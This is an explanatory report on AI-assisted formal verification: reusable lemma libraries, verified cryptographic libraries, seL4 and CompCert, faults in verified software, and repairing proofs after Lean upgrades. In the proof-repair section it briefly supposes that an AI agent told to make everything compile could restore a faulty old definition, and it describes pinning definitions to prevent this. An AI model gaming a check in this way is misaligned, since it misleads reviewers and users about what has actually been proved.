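*VeriBase* applies a similar idea to software. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 4,191 small programming tasks with specifications in Lean, and wrote programs with complete proofs for 3,835 of them. It then generalized its solutions. For one task, sorting integers by their last digit, it had written a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. It rewrote this function to handle any element type and any sorting rule, and changed the theorems about it to match.

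The system then discarded anything that didn't resemble material from at least three tasks, and merged what overlapped. For example, the library already had a function that lists the whole numbers from l to r when another task supplied one that lists them from 0 to n. The system kept the more general function and restated the new theorems for it. The finished library has 1,609 definitions and 3,239 theorems, and cost about $431 in model use.

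Three models then tried 281 new tasks from three benchmarks, with 30 minutes for each task. Their average success rate was 63.0 percent without the library, 73.0 percent with it, and 78.5 percent when they also had a smaller library built from other tasks in the same benchmark. The models had 661 successes with both libraries and 531 with neither. At least 173 of the 661 solutions cited a library theorem by its full name. The number that used one is probably higher, because this count leaves out shortened names and theorems that tactics used automatically.

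In one case, a theorem about the largest number in a list came from a task about how many chairs a waiting room needs. GLM 5.2 used the theorem to verify a program that removes one interval from a collection while keeping as much as possible covered. The model finished in 213 seconds with the libraries and ran out of time without them.

The researchers also gave GLM 5.2 incomplete versions of the combined library and tested it on 100 tasks.

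| What the model could search | Definitions and theorems | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 69 |
| The original solutions | 37,603 | 72 |
| Library without merging | 17,145 | 65 |
| Library without generalization | 9,964 | 71 |
| Definitions only | 2,042 | 75 |
| Theorems only | 1,399 | 74 |
| Full library | 5,940 | 85 |

Differences of a few tasks could be due to chance, but the full library's lead is large. Correct, generalized lemmas gave no improvement over having no library until the system had merged and filtered them.

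The time limit was the same with and without the library, but the cost could differ. On the Verina benchmark, the general library lowered GLM 5.2's cost per solved task, including the cost of failures, from $2.08 to $1.46. At that rate, the library would recover its $431 cost after about 700 solved tasks. On the FVAPPS benchmark, GLM saved only about a cent per solved task. DeepSeek's cost on Verina stayed between 10 and 11 cents per solved task. A library can save little money on a model this cheap, but it can still help the model solve more tasks. DeepSeek's success rate on Verina rose from 67 to 80 percent.

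*VeriBase* also includes the comparison that VeriSoftBench, the software verification benchmark described earlier, lacked. The researchers removed most of the human-written supporting theorems from VeriSoftBench's projects, built a replacement library from 183 tasks for about $19, and tested it on 100 other tasks. Average success rose from 56.3 to 77.0 percent. GLM 5.2 rose from 62 to 81 percent, close to the 84 percent it achieved with the original theorems. The researchers divided the tasks at random, so both sets probably come largely from the same projects, and the library may suit the test unusually well. A team that builds a library for its own project would have the same advantage.

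### Lemmas compared with better automation

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, two models each tried the same 30 problems, starting every run with an empty lemma library. They proved the same fact about the output array in over fifty of the sixty runs. They also repeatedly proved that an entry of a matrix product equals the result of the loop that computes it.

The results only partly support the paper's prediction that better automation would narrow the gap between the models. Claude Opus 5 proved that its program matched the specification in all 30 problems, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 18. But the paper attributes six of GPT's 12 failures to the programs themselves. Five of these programs, all for simple functions, didn't match the specification bit for bit, and one mishandled invalid numbers. Since no lemma or tactic can prove an incorrect program correct, better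 automation or a permanent library could have helped GPT solve at most the other six problems, which combine a matrix product with another function.

In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) tested the value of lemmas and automation separately. For each unproved goal, their system, CoCo-Prover, chooses whether to run automatic tactics without calling a model, have the model write a proof, propose a helper lemma that several goals could share, or look for the cause of a failure. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the full system solved all 30 test problems for $111. Without the automatic step, it solved 29 for $117. Without helper lemmas, it solved 27 for $157.

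Shared lemmas therefore saved far more than automation in this test. However, the model could still call tactics in the proofs it wrote, so removing the automatic step took away only part of the automation. The system also shares each lemma only among the goals of a single task. The experiment supports proving a common fact once, but it doesn't show that a permanent library would save as much.

### Dividing the work by price

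A project can use an expensive model for planning and cheaper ones for proofs. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works this way and compares seven models that could write the proofs. Each model had one attempt at each of 52 lemmas from four completed Lean projects, and could use everything that came before the lemma in its project.

| Model | Lemmas proved | Cost per proved lemma |
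|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo | 52 | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | $0.421 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 51 | $0.162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | $0.526 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 49 | $0.398 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 | $0.041 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45 | $0.218 |

The models' cost per lemma varied by a factor of 13, but their success rates were too close to rank them reliably. Running Opus on all 52 lemmas cost about $26. A team could start with DeepSeek V4 Flash, for about $2, and pass its five failures to Opus. At Opus's average cost per attempt, this would cost about $4.40 in total. The total could be higher if those five lemmas were unusually hard, but three of the failures were network timeouts.

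This is good evidence that cheap models can prove routine lemmas in a well-prepared project. It doesn't show how much the preparation helped, because Asher and colleagues did not test the models without the earlier material. Most of the lemmas were also fairly easy, and 39 of the 52 had original proofs of at most 15 lines.

Cheap models do much worse on larger projects. Yao and colleagues ran CoCo-Prover with three models on Verina's 189 small tasks and on 43 proof tasks from Vero, which are based on whole software projects.

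| Model | Verina tasks solved | Cost of the solved Verina tasks | Vero tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | $245 | 53.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.4% | $537 | 60.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | $80 | 14.0% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash is the obvious choice for the small tasks, but it solved only six of the Vero tasks. Each model had to propose its own helper lemmas, and DeepSeek probably solved so few because it couldn't find the right ones for large projects. If so, lemmas from a stronger model should help it considerably, but Yao and colleagues didn't test this, since they used a single model for every job in a run.

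Agents can also fail to reuse lemmas that already exist. When Numina Fuse was used to formalize the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a problem in geometry, its agents kept proving lemmas again instead of citing them. The developers therefore added an agent to search Mathlib and the project for existing results. For the last two weeks of the project, one researcher worked outside Fuse and directed the frontier models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which added about 592,000 lines. When speed matters more than cost, a team may prefer to use strong models for everything.

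### What makes a lemma reusable

The best sign that a lemma will be useful again is that several problems have already needed it. DreamProver and VeriBase both select lemmas this way, and both did much worse without their selection steps. LEGO-Prover also tried to generalize its lemmas but didn't check whether more than one problem needed each generalized lemma. Newer models presumably write better lemmas too, but that can't explain the differences between versions of DreamProver that used the same model.

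A lemma also needs the right level of generality. VeriBase's theorem about inserting into a sorted list became useful for other tasks once it was no longer specific to last digits. The hardware prover CircuitProver, described earlier, generalizes its theorems in a similar way. In software, a theorem is also more useful when the library includes the function it describes. GLM 5.2 solved about ten more tasks with both theorems and functions than with either alone.

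Some subjects allow more reuse than others. Over half of VeriBase's general library is about lists, because so many small programs process them. When the researchers built versions from 100, 500 and 4,191 tasks, most of the improvement in speed came from the first 500, although the success rate kept rising. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined TroVE, a system that collects Python functions while solving mathematical word problems. Across 3,201 questions, it reused its own functions in only three correct solutions. The researchers suspect that the questions were too varied and that Python's existing libraries already covered what they had in common. Before having a model write lemmas, a team should therefore check that its future proofs will have something in common that existing libraries lack.

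### Whether anyone has run the full test

A full test of the strategy needs a strong model to build the library, a clearly weaker model to use it, and tasks that the builder has not seen. The weaker model must also have the same budget with and without the library. None of these studies meets all four conditions.

| Study | Builder compared with user | Tasks new to the library | Budget with and without the library |
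|---|---|---|---|
| *LEGO-Prover* | Same model | No, the library grew during the test | Equal attempts |
| Zhang and colleagues (DreamProver) | Apparently the same model | Yes | Not matched |
| *VeriBase* | About equally strong | Yes | Equal time but different costs |
| Yao and colleagues (CoCo-Prover) | Same model | No, each task has its own lemmas | Costs reported but not matched |

*VeriBase* comes closest to this setup, but its models were about equally strong. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which built the library, solved an average of 64 percent of the tasks without it, and the other two models solved 62 and 63 percent. The results show that models can benefit from lemmas written by another model of similar ability. A much weaker model might benefit more, because it has more to gain, or less, because it may not know how to apply the lemmas. The small provers in TheoremBench differed in this way.

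Most of what the missing experiment needs already exists. VeriBase's libraries are public, so researchers could give them to a small prover with a fixed budget. They could also have a frontier model build a second library from the same 4,191 tasks, to test whether a stronger builder writes lemmas that help the small prover more. If it doesn't, teams could use a cheaper model to build the library.

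## Reusing verified components in production software

People who install a verified program benefit from its proof without proving anything themselves. For example, Amazon's cryptographic library AWS-LC contains many verified parts and performs trillions of operations a day, according to *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* (Kostic and Chapman, 2026).

Reusing a component's theorems in a new proof is rarer and harder than reusing its code. Suppose we want to prove that a messaging app never delivers a corrupted message. Although a billion phones already run the app's encryption code, we still need a theorem about that code, stated in our proof assistant's language, and a proof that the app always meets the theorem's conditions when it calls the code.

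### Verified cryptography

Cryptography is well suited to verification because a public standard defines the correct output, and because some of its worst bugs are rare arithmetic errors, such as a lost carry, that tests easily miss.

The developers of HACL* write the library in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and translate it into C with a tool. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports that 245,000 lines of verified F* produce 135,000 lines of C and assembly, which Firefox and Linux use. *The Last Mile* (2019) names the private-network software WireGuard as another user and finds that HACL*'s C code can be as fast as the fastest unverified C. That speed requires an ordinary compiler, which users must then trust.

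EverCrypt offers many verified algorithms through one interface and picks a version that suits the user's processor. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody* reports that it matches hand-tuned code from OpenSSL, a widely used library, but that such purpose-built libraries had not been widely adopted by 2021. The paper's team therefore verified two algorithms already in AWS-LC instead of asking users to switch.

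A production library also needs many near-copies of each algorithm, such as one for each type of processor. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) presents HACL*'s solution, which is to prove one general version and generate the specialized copies from it.

Fiat-Crypto, a Rocq project, takes this idea further. Elliptic-curve cryptography needs arithmetic modulo a large prime, and different curves use different primes. Fiat-Crypto's developers proved general methods that work for many of them. One relies on the fact that for any whole numbers a, b, s and c,

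a + s·b ≡ a + c·b (mod s − c)

because the two sides differ by (s − c)·b. To reduce 100 modulo 13, we can write 13 as 16 − 3, so that s = 16 and c = 3. Since 100 = 4 + 16·6, we can replace it with 4 + 3·6 = 22. Since 22 = 6 + 16·1, we can replace that with 6 + 3·1 = 9, which is the right remainder. For the popular prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19, the same rule lets a program multiply everything above the 255th bit by 19 and add it to the rest, which is much faster than dividing.

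To generate code for a new prime, Fiat-Crypto works in four steps:

1. The user supplies the prime, the processor's word size and the number of words that will hold each value.
2. Fiat-Crypto puts these numbers into the general program and does every calculation that depends only on them.
3. It works out how large each remaining value can get, and stops if one might not fit in a machine word.
4. It prints the result as C or another language.

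Proofs cover the second and third steps for every set of inputs, so the user gets verified arithmetic without proving anything. Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL uses the generated code. AWS-LC, which began as a copy of BoringSSL, also uses it for some curves, according to Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*.

Amazon's s2n-bignum library supplies other arithmetic for AWS-LC. Its developers write assembly code by hand and use the proof assistant HOL Light to prove that the exact bytes of machine code give the right answer for all permitted inputs. The proof therefore doesn't depend on a compiler or assembler, and it lets programmers use optimizations that would otherwise be too risky. Amazon Science's *Formal verification makes RSA faster* reports that verified, optimized code raised the number of RSA signatures per second on one Amazon processor by 33 to 94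 percent.

### Two verified versions of ML-KEM

ML-KEM is a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers, and ML-DSA is the corresponding standard for signatures. Symbolic Software (2026) lists mlkem-native, an open-source version of ML-KEM, as part of both AWS-LC and liboqs, a popular library for trying out quantum-resistant algorithms. Amazon Web Services' *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale* reports that mlkem-native runs 2.08 to 2.78 times as fast as earlier implementations on Amazon's own processors and 1.5 to 2 times as fast on x86 processors.

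Kostic and Chapman count 36 HOL Light proofs for mlkem-native's assembly code and 191 proofs for its C code. The assembly proofs show that the code calculates the right answer. The C proofs mainly rule out memory errors, overflows and similar faults. According to mlkem-native's documentation, nobody has proved that the C code computes what the standard requires, so its developers rely on tests for that. A user who hears only that the library is verified could easily assume that this has been proved too.

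Apple proved more about its own versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They are part of corecrypto, its cryptographic library, which runs on over 2.5 billion devices. *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* describes Isabelle proofs that the C code matches the standards, except for some ML-DSA message sizes that one tool couldn't handle. The proofs took more than 50,000 steps and a new collection of reusable lemmas. The work exposed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could have produced wrong results in rare cases, and an error in someone else's proof. Apple still assumes the compiler works correctly.

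### Whether new proofs build on old theorems

After finishing the ML-KEM proofs, Kostic wanted similar proofs for ML-DSA. The algorithms are closely related, but ML-KEM's coefficients have 12 bits and ML-DSA's have 23, so theorems about one don't apply to the other. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code and proof for a routine, along with the ML-DSA code, and asked for the ML-DSA proof. Claude drafted it and Kostic corrected it with Claude's help. In two weeks they verified ML-DSA's number theoretic transform (NTT), a method for multiplying polynomials quickly, and its inverse. A routine that selects random coefficients took another week, although the ML-KEM version had needed 2,800 lines of proof for 150 lines of code.

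This is good evidence that an old proof can serve as a pattern. The project also reused s2n-bignum's processor models and proof-writing tactics. But Kostic and Chapman don't say how long the original proofs took, so we can't calculate how much time reuse saved or separate the effect of the old proofs from that of a better AI model.

An existing theorem is hard to reuse directly when the new proof is in a different tool. AWS-LC's elliptic-curve proofs use SAW, a program that checks C code, while the underlying arithmetic has proofs in HOL Light and Rocq. Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) explains that the SAW proofs assume the arithmetic is correct. This avoids proving it again, but no single proof assistant checks the whole argument. *Bignum-Lean*, an attempt to bring s2n-bignum's proofs to Lean, has to port them.

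Theorem reuse works better within one project. Apple first proved that its C routines meet the standard. For each routine it had rewritten in assembly for speed, it then had to prove only that the assembly does the same as the C, which is much easier than relating machine instructions to abstract mathematics.

### seL4 and the cost of changing it

The developers of seL4, the operating system core described at the start, reported in 2009 that about nine of the roughly 20 person-years had gone into tools, libraries and other groundwork, and the other 11 into the proof itself. They forecast that a similar proof for a new system would take six, which would be a large saving from reuse and experience.

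They also recorded what it cost to repair the proof after changes during development:

| Change | Size of the change | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| New call that combines existing ones | One day to design and write | Under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the prototype's code changed and 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to answer a message | Under 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

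The size of a change is evidently a poor guide to how much work it takes to re-verify. The single-use permissions needed little code, but they broke facts that the proof relied on throughout the system. Local optimizations always took little work to re-verify. These figures predate AI provers, which may have changed the amount of work considerably.

seL4's developers have seen no bugs in its verified parts, according to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on the proof assistant behind Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine. In a US military research programme, engineers ran seL4 on an unmanned helicopter, and professional attackers who controlled one part of its software could not reach the flight controls. *PARseL* (2023) combines seL4 with cryptography from HACL* in a small program that lets others check what software a device is running.

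Later proofs have built directly on seL4's theorems. Its developers proved that the system stops programs from changing or reading data without permission. They worked mostly with a short abstract specification, then used the existing correctness proof to extend the results to the C code, so they did not have to reason about thousands of lines of C again.

### CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows. It took about three person-years to build and prove. Manufacturers have used it for safety-critical software, including engine controls for emergency generators at nuclear plants.

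CompCert is also the best example of a component whose theorems help other projects. Researchers can use the Verified Software Toolchain to prove that a C program is correct, and CompCert's theorem extends the result to the machine code, so they never have to reason about machine instructions. The developers of HACL*'s translator also relied on CompCert's formal definition of C when they proved, on paper, that the translation preserves a program's behaviour.

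Users get CompCert's guarantee only if they compile with it. HACL* users can compile with CompCert or with an ordinary compiler such as GCC, which usually produces faster code.

### Where verified software has failed

Three investigations looked for faults in verified software. The table shows where they found them.

| Software | Faults | Unverified code | Specification or proof | Verification tools |
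|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (2017) | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| CompCert (2011) | 11 | At least 6 | 2 | None reported |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (2026) | 13 | 9 | 4 | None reported |

None of these faults broke a property that the developers had both stated correctly and actually proved.

The figures in the first row come from *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). The researchers spent more than eight months examining three verified research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. They looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the hardest part to get right, and found none. In one year of bug reports for four popular unverified systems, they found 12 such mistakes.

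Most of the 11 faults in unverified code were in the thin layer that connects the proved program to the network and disk. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. One crash came from code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function gave the right answers but could use up the available memory, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

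If the prover crashed, IronFleet's build program reported success for any input, including a program that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's specification also didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues removed the program's exactly-once guarantee by changing seven lines, and it still passed verification.

The developers confirmed all the problems. IronFleet's developers didn't consider the missing requirement a bug, because their definition of correctness doesn't include it, but they added a comment to make this clear. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds whenever the network meets the proof's assumptions, and suggested ways to ensure that it does.

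The CompCert faults came from a study that tested 11 compilers on random programs and found more than 325 bugs. Six were in CompCert's front end, which had no proof at the time. In one case, it compared −1 with a small positive number as if neither could be negative, and got the wrong answer. Two others arose because CompCert's model of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end. The testers then spent about six processor-years testing a development version and found no more cases where it produced wrong code.

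### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a cryptography company, develops libcrux, a Rust library with partly verified versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Its main critic is Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, which has its own ML-KEM implementation. His paper *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes 13 faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

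Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on February 12 that verified libraries still need testing, that libcrux was an early release, and that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. He accepted blame for one of the faults. He also said that in his nine years of experience with HACL*, most bugs were in unverified C code and two were in specifications.

The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) described three faults in libcrux's specifications and proofs. ML-KEM compresses numbers to d bits and later expands them. The standard's formula for expanding y is

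(3,329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down

Cryspen's specification had 1,664 in place of 2^(d−1). For d = 1 and y = 1, the right answer is 1,665, but the specification gives 2,496. Both formulas give 0 for d = 11 and y = 0, so Symbolic Software exaggerates when it claims that the specification is wrong for every input. The specification of encryption also left out a step. The running code was correct in both cases, so these mistakes did not put users at risk.

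The third fault was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. No verifier should accept this, but libcrux's build settings skipped the slowest proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated check that turned them back on. Cryspen's documentation still listed the file as fully verified. Kobeissi's fourth example is an incorrect specification of a processor instruction, which undermines some of the ML-DSA proofs.

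Bhargavan was right that the known faults in running code were outside the verified parts. But he also said in his reply that Cryspen rechecks all the proofs before accepting a change, and Symbolic Software's evidence from the build files contradicts this. The discrepancy matters because a proof provides no guarantee if nobody runs it. Symbolic Software reports that Cryspen fixed two faults in its ML-DSA code in March, and Cryspen's security advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* credits Kobeissi with first reporting two others.

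### A weakness in the algorithm itself

Verified code can also implement an algorithm that turns out to be weak. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models, working with a researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. A verified implementation of HAWK would have been just as vulnerable, because it would have followed the same specification. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs about the security of ML-KEM itself, but those proofs assume that a mathematical problem is hard, and nobody has proved that it is.

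### Combining verified components

When one component passes data to another, its output has to satisfy the other's input conditions. In an example from the mlkem-native documentation, the HOL Light theorem for the NTT routine covers inputs from −8,191 to 8,191 and guarantees outputs from −23,594 to 23,594. The tool that checks the C code uses matching conditions, "absolute value below 8,192" for inputs and "below 23,595" for outputs. If the input condition had been "at most 8,192", the C code could have passed the routine a number that the theorem doesn't cover. The outputs can also be too large for another routine with the same input limit, unless the program reduces them first. The missing step that Apple found in ML-DSA caused a similar problem.

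People keep mlkem-native's two sets of conditions consistent by hand, helped by comments in the code. Apple instead had a program translate its model of the C code into Isabelle, where Apple could prove that the routines fit together. Automating this translation removes one source of human error, though Apple still had to translate the standards by hand.

Each component also needs a list of its assumptions, and somebody has to check that they hold in the combined system. s2n-bignum's documentation warns that some routines give no guarantee if their input and output overlap in memory, and that a programmer may not notice this from the C header alone. Reassembling the source code can also invalidate an assumption, because a different assembler may produce different bytes from the ones in the proof. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that a complete list is valuable because it lets reviewers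 check a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code.

Finally, developers should test whatever connects the verified parts. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that test these connections, as well as the specification and the verifier, but not the proved code. The tools detected 13 of the 16 faults. The s2n-bignum team tests its processor models by running random instructions on real hardware and comparing the results. Developers can also test the verification process by adding a false statement to each module and confirming that the build fails. This check would have exposed IronFleet's faulty build program and the skipped proofs in libcrux.

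## Repairing proofs and paying for upkeep

A proof that the kernel has accepted keeps working as long as its users keep the same versions of Lean and of every library it cites. But people have to upgrade to get new lemmas or to combine two projects. Whether reuse saves money therefore depends on how often upgrades break proofs, who can repair them and who pays for the work.

### How a working proof breaks

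In the earlier example about failure rates, `MeetsTarget` said that failures divided by trials must be at most 1 in 1,000. Suppose a project uses the library's lemma `no_failures` to show that a system with no failures in 500 trials meets the target:

```lean
example : MeetsTarget 0 500 := no_failures 500
```

The library's author then renames the lemma `meetsTarget_zero`. Lean no longer recognizes the old name, so it rejects the project's proof, but anyone can repair the proof by typing the new name.

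Later, the author corrects the definition so that it also requires at least one trial. The lemma now needs an extra assumption:

```lean
theorem meetsTarget_zero (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) : MeetsTarget 0 n :=
  ⟨hn, by norm_num⟩
```

This breaks the project's proof again, because the proof doesn't show that 500 is positive. The repair takes a little more thought this time:

```lean
example : MeetsTarget 0 500 := meetsTarget_zero 500 (by norm_num)
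```

If another project had used the lemma with n = 0 to certify an untested machine, its proof could not be repaired, because the statement it was meant to prove is now false. An AI agent told to make everything compile could still do so by restoring the old definition.

Proofs also break when someone reorganizes a library's files, or when a tactic changes its behaviour, as in the earlier example where a new simplification lemma makes the next step fail. In verified software, the code changes too, and seL4's developers found that even a small change could take a person-year to re-verify.

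Lean has a new version every month. *Lean Refactor* (2026) reports that even minor releases of Lean and Mathlib often rename declarations and break imports, so many projects stay on one fixed version.

### What Mathlib's move to Lean 4 left behind

The largest breakage in Mathlib's history was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which is in practice a different language. Mario Carneiro wrote a program that translated as much as it could, and people fixed the rest. Baanen and colleagues report that the community ported about a million lines in ten months, roughly a dozen files a day, and finished in the summer of 2023.

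The porters worked quickly by leaving a "porting note" wherever they had to use a workaround. Baanen and colleagues put the number of notes at well over 5,000. Morrison (2023) reported about 7,500 in June 2023 in *triage of "Porting notes"*. A year later, *Technical Debt Counters* (github mathlib4 bot, 2024) still listed 7,371. The number then fell by 518 in four weeks, and in early 2025 three developers dealt with more than two thirds of the notes. About 1,500 remained in mid-2025.

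The number of notes hardly fell until somebody set aside time for them. Waiting did help, though, because new Lean features made many of them obsolete. A team can therefore reasonably postpone some repairs, especially if a coming release may make them unnecessary.

Mathlib now posts a weekly count of its known workarounds. Baanen and colleagues warn that people tend to fix what the count includes and neglect problems that are harder to measure, such as directories that no longer make sense.

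### Warnings and rule-based repair

Most breakages are simple. According to Baanen and colleagues, the vast majority of adjustments are new names for theorems, definitions or files, and superficial changes of syntax. When Mathlib's contributors rename a lemma, they keep the old name working for several months:

```lean
@[deprecated (since := "2026-11-02")]
alias no_failures := meetsTarget_zero
```

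A project that uses `no_failures` still compiles, and Lean displays a warning with the new name. Mathlib's contributors do something similar for files. Prototype tools can make the replacements automatically, so this kind of repair doesn't need an AI model.

Changed definitions need more complex rules. Talia Ringer and colleagues built a tool for Rocq, Pumpkin Pi, that repairs proofs when the old and new versions of a data type contain the same information. For example, a library might switch from writing numbers as tallies to writing them in binary. The tool rewrites the old proofs to use the new type, using functions that convert each version into the other and proofs that converting there and back changes nothing.

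This method is predictable, but it can't handle a change that adds or removes information. The old `MeetsTarget` accepted a system with no trials and the new one doesn't, so no conversion between them could repair a proof that relied on that case.

Library developers can also find breakages before a release. Isabelle's developers already have tools that test a change on the projects that depend on it. Lean FRO plans to continue its work on similar tests for Lean between September 2026 and February 2027. Such tests let the person making a change see how much work it would cause for everyone else, but they don't repair anything.

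### Repair by AI agents

Lean Pool, the archive of separate projects described earlier, has the most detailed record of AI repair. When a new version of Lean or Mathlib appears, a program first compiles every project unchanged. It then assigns each project that fails to an AI agent, and finally checks the repaired projects together. Ilin reports how many projects each upgrade broke:

| Upgrade of Lean | Projects tested | Projects that failed |
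|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 |

Versions marked "rc" are release candidates, which developers publish for testing before the final release. Across the six upgrades, 41 percent of the tests failed. A project counts as failing even if only one of its thousands of proofs breaks, so the share of broken proofs was much lower. Version numbers are a poor guide to how many projects an upgrade will break. The move from 4.33 to 4.34 broke three projects, while the move from the 4.34 release candidate to the final version broke 97.

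In that last upgrade, the agents' first repairs did not get the whole archive to compile. That took more work, including updates to the lemmas and definitions that other code relied on. The record is good evidence that AI agents can keep a large archive working, but weaker evidence that they can do so without supervision, since maintainers oversee what goes into the archive.

Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that builds on Mathlib, upgrades much more often. Every hour, a program looks for the newest version of Mathlib that has compiled successfully and proposes an update to it. That version remains the target while AI agents repair Tau Ceti, even if newer ones appear. The agents save unfinished repairs between sessions. The update takes effect only after it passes Tau Ceti's usual checks and review, and the next hourly run chooses a new target.

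Frequent updates keep each repair small and make it easier to find the cause of a failure. They also require someone to pay for agents and computers all year, even when no user needs the latest Mathlib.

Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin proposed a policy that requires much less upkeep, for a library called "merely true". With each new version of Lean, its maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiles and announce the deletions, and interested agents could repair and restore the files. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman worries that large parts of the library would regularly vanish, and would rather keep each broken theorem's statement and mark its proof as missing. This seems better for reuse, because a repair agent would know exactly what to prove and other authors could see what they had lost.

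### Which repairs weaker models can do

Repair suits weaker models because the old proof usually shows how the argument goes, Lean's error message shows where it fails, and the kernel rejects a bad repair. A weak model can try many times without much risk, as long as it can't change the theorem's statement or any definition the statement depends on.

The model's knowledge of the library is probably out of date, though. *Lean Refactor* compared the training cutoffs of recent frontier models with Mathlib's releases and found that every cutoff came before the latest versions. Its system therefore records which Mathlib version each piece of proof advice applies to, and gives the model only what fits the user's version. A small model with an up-to-date list of changes could well repair a proof that a larger model without one would get wrong.

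Larger changes are harder. *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes APE-Bench I, a benchmark that takes its tasks from Mathlib's edit history. The leading models of the time did well on local edits but much worse on complex ones. Current models are far stronger, but weaker models may still show the same pattern.

A direct test would give small and large models the same broken proofs from one Mathlib upgrade and compare their success rates and costs. Without one, the closest evidence is the earlier comparison of models on 52 lemmas from completed projects, where DeepSeek V4 Flash proved 47 at about four cents each. The models had to prove those lemmas from scratch, so a cheap model should do at least as well when it has an old proof to work from. Weaker models can therefore probably already repair most proofs that break because of a new name, a missing assumption or a slightly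 different tactic.

Experts are still needed when the meaning of a definition changes. They have to decide whether a theorem that no longer holds needs an extra assumption, or whether the new definition is wrong. Redesigning many related lemmas also takes judgment, because there may be several ways to make everything compile, and some will be much easier to build on than others.

Some changes need expert review even though they break nothing. For example, the correction to `MeetsTarget` changed what the lemma `two_parts` covers but not the wording of its statement. An expert who had already approved the lemma might not notice that its meaning had changed.

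*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that deals with this problem. When a reviewer approves a statement, the tool stores a fingerprint of it and of the definitions it depends on. If the statement or any of those definitions later changes, the tool flags the statement for a new review. Reviewers can also pin a definition so that neither people nor AI agents can change it. Pinning `MeetsTarget` would have stopped a repair agent from restoring the faulty version.

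Che and colleagues tested the tool on 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib revisions with 12,898 artificial review decisions. It sent 118 of the decisions (0.9 percent) back for another review. Reviewers would therefore repeat very little work after a typical revision, though the repeats would add up over many revisions. The test did not measure whether reviewers would make the right decision the second time.

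### Reviewers' time

AI can now produce and repair proofs much faster than people can decide which ones belong in a library. Mathlib had 1,065 open contributions in September 2024 (Mathlib, 2024), and Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 in mid-2025. Some of these were waiting for changes from their authors or for other contributions, rather than for a reviewer. The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* put the number waiting for review at about 300 in late 2025, with a median wait of around two weeks.

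The number of people who can accept contributions to Mathlib has hardly changed. Slides from October 2025 on the work of Baanen and colleagues list 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, including 26 maintainers, who can accept contributions. By August 2026, Mathlib had 770 contributors and 28 maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers with teaching or other academic duties. Other reviewers reduce the maintainers' work. In the year to mid-2025, a reviewer had already approved about one in three accepted contributions before a maintainer looked at them.

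Slow reviews also delay maintenance. In June 2024, Morrison cleaned up some outdated settings in Mathlib, then learned that Michael Rothgang had already submitted much the same change. Morrison hadn't seen it because the queue had become too long to read.

It is hard to tell how much AI has added to the queue of open contributions. thequantummilkman writes that AI coding tools have contributed to its growth and that maintainers report more spam, but found no figures that track this over time. The queue was also growing before AI agents could write long Lean proofs reliably.

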